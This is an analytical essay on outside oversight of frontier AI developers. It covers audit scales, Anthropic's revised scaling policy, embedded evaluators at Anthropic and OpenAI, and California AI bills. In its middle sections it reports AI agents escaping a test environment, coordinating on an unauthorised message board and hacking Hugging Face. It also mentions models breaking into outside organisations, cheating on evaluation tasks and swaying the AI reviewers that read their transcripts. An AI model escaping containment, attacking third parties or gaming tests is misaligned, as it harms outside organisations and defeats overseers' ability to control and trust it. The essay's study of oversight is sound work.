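The paper that proposed the scale described AAL-1 as the peak of industry practice at the time, so even the best outside assessments of early 2026 earned the lowest grade. The top of the scale is hard to reach because it requires assessors to rule out deception by the company. To do that in its review of Anthropic, METR would have needed to confirm the computing estimates and the checklist answers without relying on Anthropic's staff.

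Brundage and colleagues wanted standard terms for hiring auditors, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. An accreditation scheme would certify them, and a supervisory body could revoke their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues did not settle how to pay auditors, but called for urgent work on alternative ways of paying them that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

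The question of how auditors are paid should probably come first. Gujarat's old system had similar safeguards and still failed while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on audit quality. This is closer to what worked in Gujarat, because the checks could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in the experiment there.

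The co-authors also want governments to require audits from developers that sell to them, and to clear up uncertainty about insurance for AI risks. Both measures would make it more profitable for a company to prove its safety. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out audits or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in the market growing, but they also know better than most what current reviews miss.

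A shortage of people would slow any such scheme. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in September 2026 that the nonprofit was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published two months before the audit proposal, describes three forms of outside assessment: outside organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model, specialists try the model on tasks from their own fields, and reviewers comment on OpenAI's methods.

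OpenAI used a methods review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download. It wanted to know whether someone could retrain them to become dangerous, which few outsiders had the equipment to test. Reviewers, including METR, studied OpenAI's approach over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. It responded well to the criticism and gave up very little control.

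OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. That promise helps, but it does not remove the pressure to report favorable results on an assessor who wants to be hired again.

OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect secrets and ensure accuracy. To its credit, it printed excerpts from its contracts, whereas it had not disclosed such terms when outsiders tested o3. One excerpt requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing anything and does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. It also treats results from unreleased models as confidential, meaning models that the public still cannot use on the proposed publication date.

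For a model on its way to customers, the delay may be short. But if OpenAI keeps a model for its own research, the results stay confidential for as long as the model does, unless OpenAI agrees to release them. METR had said the public knew too little about the risks of such models. Another excerpt is looser, ending confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets and letting researchers publish results from the public version of a model. OpenAI pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that it had cleared for publication, which show that it often gives permission. Outsiders would have trouble learning of a refusal, because the contract terms are confidential.

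In May 2026 OpenAI followed this with *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises evaluators on how to design tests and report results. For instance, METR first estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could manage tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded the successes in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI asks evaluators to report such corrections, to say how much computing power they allowed the model, and to use software that brings out its full ability.

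This is good technical advice, and it does not obviously favour OpenAI, because a test that draws out everything a model can do is more likely to find dangerous abilities. But the guidance does not cover who should choose evaluators, how they should be paid or what they may publish, questions that take up much of the audit proposal. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria. A developer that helps write the testing standards, picks the testers and approves their reports has a lot of influence over the outcome, even if all its advice is sound.

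### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with an unusually demanding promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise.

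Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite added that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

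Critics thought the change gave up the policy's main point. TIME noted that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that they would resist market pressure to rush. A promise that lapses when competitors race ahead is poor evidence of that. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had ever required the company to pause. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, had not yet arisen.

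Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he is right, competition is only part of the problem, and Anthropic might not have known how to show that its next model was safe even if every rival had agreed to wait. Anthropic conceded some of this when it wrote that it could not yet specify which tests or protections future models would need.

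Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. But a commitment that a company can withdraw when it is about to become burdensome never offered as much assurance as it seemed to, and outsiders who relied on it had no way to object.

### What the new policy added

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a pledge to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal model it thinks poses significant extra risk, and explains why the benefits justify the dangers. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its progress, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. An outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures.

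The policy commits Anthropic to a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the redactions are so extensive that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions. For other reports, it will "work toward" outside review. METR reviewed one section of the February report and published its comments in May.

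Anthropic's terms for reviewers are better than those in OpenAI's stricter excerpt. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. Anthropic treats a model's size and cost as confidential, so a reviewer could say that the company had understated a risk but might be unable to give the figures behind the claim.

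The review has less effect on decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy first approve the report and any release plans. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their review within 30 days. A damning review could therefore appear after the model is already in use. Anthropic says it hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may require this later. A stronger check applies if Anthropic defends a decision largely on the ground that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, because the board and the trust must then both approve the report.

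Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of changes that since April the trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, so this was a real improvement in how reviewers are chosen. Another amendment that month confirmed that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. By 8 July the company had revised the policy four times since February. Some revisions strengthened the policy, but Anthropic could reverse them just as quickly.

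### Whether a promise can hold when rivals make none

A simple example shows why Anthropic's argument is hard to dismiss. Two developers each choose whether to pause until they have better protections. The first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for developer A, and the second is how good it is for developer B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
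| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both would rather pause together than race, since 3 is more than 2. But A does better by continuing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. If A promises to pause regardless, B continues and A gets 0. B also knows that A will be tempted to break the promise.

Suppose each developer promises to pause only if the other does, and each can see whether the other has kept its word. Neither can pull ahead by cheating, so they can only pause together or race together, and both prefer to pause. The assumed payoffs may also be too pessimistic, since a developer that feared a catastrophe might value winning the race at only 2.5. It would then gladly pause if it were sure its rival would, and would need reassurance more than a threat.

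Anthropic's new commitments follow this logic. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If a single rival adopts a better protection that would be no harder for Anthropic to copy, it will try to keep up but will not necessarily delay.

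Anthropic's commitment does not cover a close race in which some rivals are careless, which is also when it would lose the most by pausing. The requirement that all competitors be careful is demanding, because one developer that refuses to show its work can release Anthropic from the commitment. If there were five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all five would do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

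A promise to accept scrutiny depends much less on what rivals do than a promise to pause does. Publishing a Risk Report takes some staff time and may reveal a few secrets, whereas a six-month pause could lose a developer its place in the market. Anthropic accordingly made its promise to pause conditional on its competitors' conduct but promised the reports regardless. It is therefore reasonable to expect voluntary reviews to continue under competition, at least while they don't delay a release.

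Such reviews could also make conditional promises to pause more believable. Competitors will not let each other inspect their laboratories, but an evaluator with access to all of them could confirm that each was keeping its promise. The Frontier Risk Report comes closest to this so far, but it covered only four companies, each of which controlled its own evidence. Anthropic wrote in its policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate. Anthropic could not create that arrangement by changing its own rules.

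## Evaluators placed inside the companies, July to December 2026

Before July 2026, METR had mostly reviewed the risk of possible future harm. That month, OpenAI had to decide what to show outsiders after a real failure. AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

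### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, describes the terms. OpenAI at first offered two days, starting on 29 July. The researchers could study the agents' logs only inside its San Francisco offices, where they stayed until 10 p.m. each night. OpenAI then asked them back twice to work on unanswered questions, for a total of six days.

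OpenAI originally planned a two-day investigation but extended it to six, and the extra days changed the findings. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but it could have refused.

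There were more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI models similar to those under investigation. Wijk said that this AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

OpenAI also limited what the investigation covered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while the Times says the scope was the single week of the attack. Either period is much shorter than the two months that OpenAI's own account covered in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the outsiders had arguably not examined the most important part, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had asked for more in late July, when it called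 for investigators to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The researchers fared better on publication. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Reuters reported that the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings. They also disclosed that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

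METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but its reviewers admitted that wanting evaluators to be invited back had influenced their report. Few reviewers would admit this, and it makes the rest of the report easier to trust. Still, readers cannot know how a team without the same worry would have presented the findings.

In another exercise that summer, OpenAI gave outside evaluators three weeks of deep access but very little freedom to publish, whereas the incident investigators had a few days and considerable freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside the company testing the system that monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany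 them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access", meaning the same access to models, documents and colleagues as the company's own researchers. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

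Grossman's theory predicts something like this, with one developer offering to let evaluators in and a competitor following to avoid looking worse. But the theory is about companies that offer proof, and at this stage these two had offered only promises. Both had also recently had embarrassing incidents, and researchers had left Anthropic while publicly warning about the technology's dangers. A wish to calm the public would explain the pledges equally well.

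In September, evaluators published a letter on the minimum conditions for their work, trying to set the terms before the companies did. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

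On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls SpaceXAI. Among other steps, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

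That went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which covered outside testing of models but not outside review of a company's safety practices. The signatories did not settle how such a review should work, so a company could choose a friendly consultancy, show it a few documents and publish nothing, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken its word. Nobody can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

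### Bargaining over the final text

The companies were publicly promising independence, but two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, but here an employee may speak less freely to an evaluator when a company observer is in the room. Because the field is so small, a ban on working at two companies at once could also leave fewer people able to compare them.

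Some commercially sensitive information is also evidence about risk, as Anthropic's computing estimates were in METR's 2025 review. A company allowed to remove anything commercially sensitive could therefore remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusion while leaving the conclusion unchanged.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. This confirms part of what Reuters' sources said. A trial period makes some sense for an evaluator that has never handled the company's secrets, provided the trial ends.

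OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring exercise that summer had not followed this practice. Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. If a company defines "confidential" broadly, such a term gives it much the same power as a right to approve the full text.

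### Three dismissals

During these negotiations OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

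Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has both mishandled company information and communicated with an evaluator. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three employees shared and what they were allowed to share, and neither side has published enough to settle that.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had just lost his job and may have exaggerated, but most people would be careful after seeing three colleagues dismissed, regardless of who is right. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator. Without one, employees might tell an evaluator only what they were sure was safe to say.

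### Anthropic's terms for METR and Accenture

In September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, doing the work. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams.

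| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended |
| Staff and length | Six people; length unclear | Unclear |
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Anthropic, directly |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Less than METR |
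| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | Unclear |
| What may it publish? | Its own assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Anthropic gives it more limited rights than METR |
| What follows from a bad finding? | No announced duty to act | No announced duty to act |
| Can Anthropic end the arrangement? | Nothing announced would prevent it | Nothing announced would prevent it |

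METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse its power to redact, because METR could embarrass it by objecting. These are the best terms on access and publication that any large developer is known to have given an outside evaluator.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. First-level evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Second-level evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to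 redactions that they can challenge in public. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the third level.

The Accenture deal is much weaker. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic well beyond its evaluation fee. The evaluators had asked companies in their letter to avoid this kind of tie. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture does have far more staff than any non-profit, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical.

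Accenture appears to fall short of Anthropic's own standards for evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four qualities that Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs: expertise, financial and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. METR comes close to meeting all four. Accenture's claim to independence is weak, and by October it had not secured sufficient access or freedom to publish.

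Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would struggle just to read what a frontier developer produces. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each METR researcher. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, especially if they choose the questions themselves, but their report would not show that everything else was in order.

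### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, soon after California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Transluce is a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, meaning it studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

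| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and a planned second assessment of monitoring | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
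| Staff and length | Six people for four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Who chose the evaluator? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each embedded person | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| What may it see? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Versions of the model from the chosen run, transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one internal, with their raw reasoning and selected tests | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
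| Contact with employees | Staff on an approved list; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What may it publish? | Two reports, after redaction, with a special rule for what employees say | Its findings, after redaction | Its own report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
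| What follows from a bad finding? | No announced duty to act | No announced duty to act | A board committee that can halt releases receives the full report | OpenAI's researchers use the findings to improve safety |
| Can OpenAI end the arrangement? | Nothing announced requires a renewal | Nothing announced requires a renewal | The two intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, without final terms | Nothing announced requires a renewal |

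Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can also teach it to cheat. METR may set its own priorities within the run and design its own experiments. This freedom is valuable because OpenAI's existing tests may have missed the most important failures. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

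Apollo's work is the largest of the four in staff time, as far as is known. If all six people work full-time, they will spend 24 person-months inside OpenAI, whereas the Hugging Face investigators spent 18 person-days. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
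4. Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

These are good questions for an outsider, because OpenAI would like to answer yes to each, and testing the finished model could not settle the first or third. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each ground is legitimate, but together they could cover almost any document a company preferred not to share.

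The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can bypass OpenAI's executives and go directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

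That last arrangement partly fills the information gap left by the settlement with California. The committee will now receive at least one report on OpenAI's safety tests from people who do not work for the company. OpenAI's formal structure would be considerably stronger if the committee routinely received every assessor's full report.

Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, which is a serious weakness. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another research prototype, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

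Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's than an overseer's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as similar to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is not in a good position to judge the resulting model.

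### When OpenAI will not confirm what an employee says

Under an unusual rule in the agreement, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

Apollo is examining whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had stopped working for ten days while agents were running inside OpenAI, the gap in the records would affect Apollo's answer.

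1. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's approved list and approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The engineer therefore cannot raise the problem with Apollo in confidence.
2. Once Apollo knows about the gap, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo may publish the information, unless OpenAI redacts it as confidential.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof, such as ten days of missing records. If it finds the proof, it may publish the finding, again subject to redaction. But it may need records that OpenAI is entitled to withhold.
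4. If Apollo finds no proof, it may not publish what the engineer said. It may say that OpenAI declined an attestation, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In the last case, readers might learn that Apollo could not confirm that monitoring had worked throughout the period, but would not learn that someone at OpenAI had described a ten-day failure.

There is a reasonable case for the rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, and a company should have a chance to correct a false claim before it is published. A good journalist would also look for a second source, but without confirmation could still report what several employees had said, along with the company's denial.

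Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to confirm awkward facts. In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst when a seller declines to answer. That reasoning is weaker here, since OpenAI might refuse to confirm a claim because it is false, unverifiable, or true and damaging. Readers could interpret a refusal better if Apollo were free to say exactly what it had asked OpenAI to confirm.

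### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's agreements do not give assessors employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In its announcement, OpenAI offered assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than Altman pledged. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. He thought it plausible that the agreements met the Accord, which sets a much lower standard.

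Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' limited access in an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages matter because employees often discuss a problem long before anyone writes a formal document about it. Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he had handled its work with outside investigators and knew what full access would involve.

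Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they could examine. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support most of what it wrote. They also support Mowshowitz's more favourable view that the assessors are credible, their questions are worthwhile, and no law required OpenAI to let them in.

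OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could use what they heard informally through the attestation process.

OpenAI is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI could have provisionally adopted either of two proposals. METR had published its own in October, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The lack of an agreed standard is a better reason to try several arrangements than to restrict all of them. Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, also without an agreed standard.

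Even with better access, evaluators would face the scientific limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the settings in which researchers tested it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that adding more systems and agents to a test makes its results less reliable. Their doubts strengthen the case for access to training data, internal records and staff, because evaluators who cannot rely on tests alone need other evidence.

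### Small evaluators and very large companies

METR raised $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, a large sum for a non-profit in this field. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 was more than 560 times as large. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put an average of at least $200 million a year into AI safety under their partnership, nearly three times METR's six-month total. OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times METR's total for Goodfire.

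METR does not need to match these sums, since examining a company costs far less than building its models. But the difference makes it harder for evaluators to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers can offer those people higher salaries and company shares. METR's difficulty in recruiting suggests that donations have not solved this problem.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that outside evaluation needed a viable business model. Evaluators already rely on three kinds of support, each with a drawback. Donations keep METR independent of developers' fees, but donors can change their priorities. Developers can pay evaluators directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture, but this gives the evaluator a reason to please its client. Transluce and METR accept free computing or free use of models, but this support comes from the company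 under examination. Nobody has yet set up a common pool like the one in Gujarat, though the six companies that signed the Accord could easily afford it.

Companies may influence evaluators more through access than through money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even if a donor doubled METR's budget, METR could still lose access for publishing a report that OpenAI disliked.

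### The other developers, and the first reports

Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft do not appear to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December. The first three signed the Accord, and Microsoft was not among the companies NPR listed. Google and Meta had at least taken part in the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI had given METR access to models. Meta had also reported a smaller incident with its own rogue agents, so it had a similar reason to invite outsiders in. The Accord set no deadline, so the four may just be slower.

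Since the pledges, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October about misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on 5 November about automated research. The second may be the report that NPR said had raised concern about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. Both reviews appeared after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but METR was still responding to Anthropic's account of its own risks, as it had in 2025, rather than choosing the subject itself.

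METR had published nothing from OpenAI's new assessments by 23 November. Transluce was not due to begin until early December, so its six weeks would end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Even if Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would last until mid-March.

METR is also investigating the cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. Its report should be a hard test of the October terms, because it will cover a real failure and Anthropic has given up the right to block it.

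## Oversight that the law requires, 2024 to 2026

Companies can't withdraw from oversight that the law requires, as Anthropic can from its arrangement with METR. A developer's behaviour while legislators debate a bill is therefore evidence of whether it wants binding oversight. But companies take positions on whole bills, so one that favours independent audits may still oppose a bill because of its penalties. Praise is also weak evidence when a governor is about to sign, because the company risks little by offering it.

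### The audit that California vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 reached California Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

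From 2026 each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor of its choice every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report, and give the state attorney general the full version on request. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

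OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risk should come from the federal government. Anthropic objected to an early version, won some changes, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it, saying it applied only to the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

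None of the three opponents singled out the audit clause, so their opposition doesn't prove that they feared audits. Altman had even recommended independent audits and a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the downsides of regulation, but he made the 2023 recommendation when no such bill was close to passing.

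### SB 53 loses its audit clause

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. An early version would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026). The legislature removed that requirement before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

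The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. When a developer releases a new model, it must say how much outside evaluators helped assess the risks, but it may answer that none did. VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) reports a fine of $1 million per violation.

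Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Anthropic said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", as quoted in Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned against state legislation. Some of the industry's largest companies put millions of dollars into a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

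OpenAI, which generally preferred federal rules, suggested in August 2025 that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company might have satisfied a state law by signing an agreement it was free to leave. After Newsom signed the California law, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

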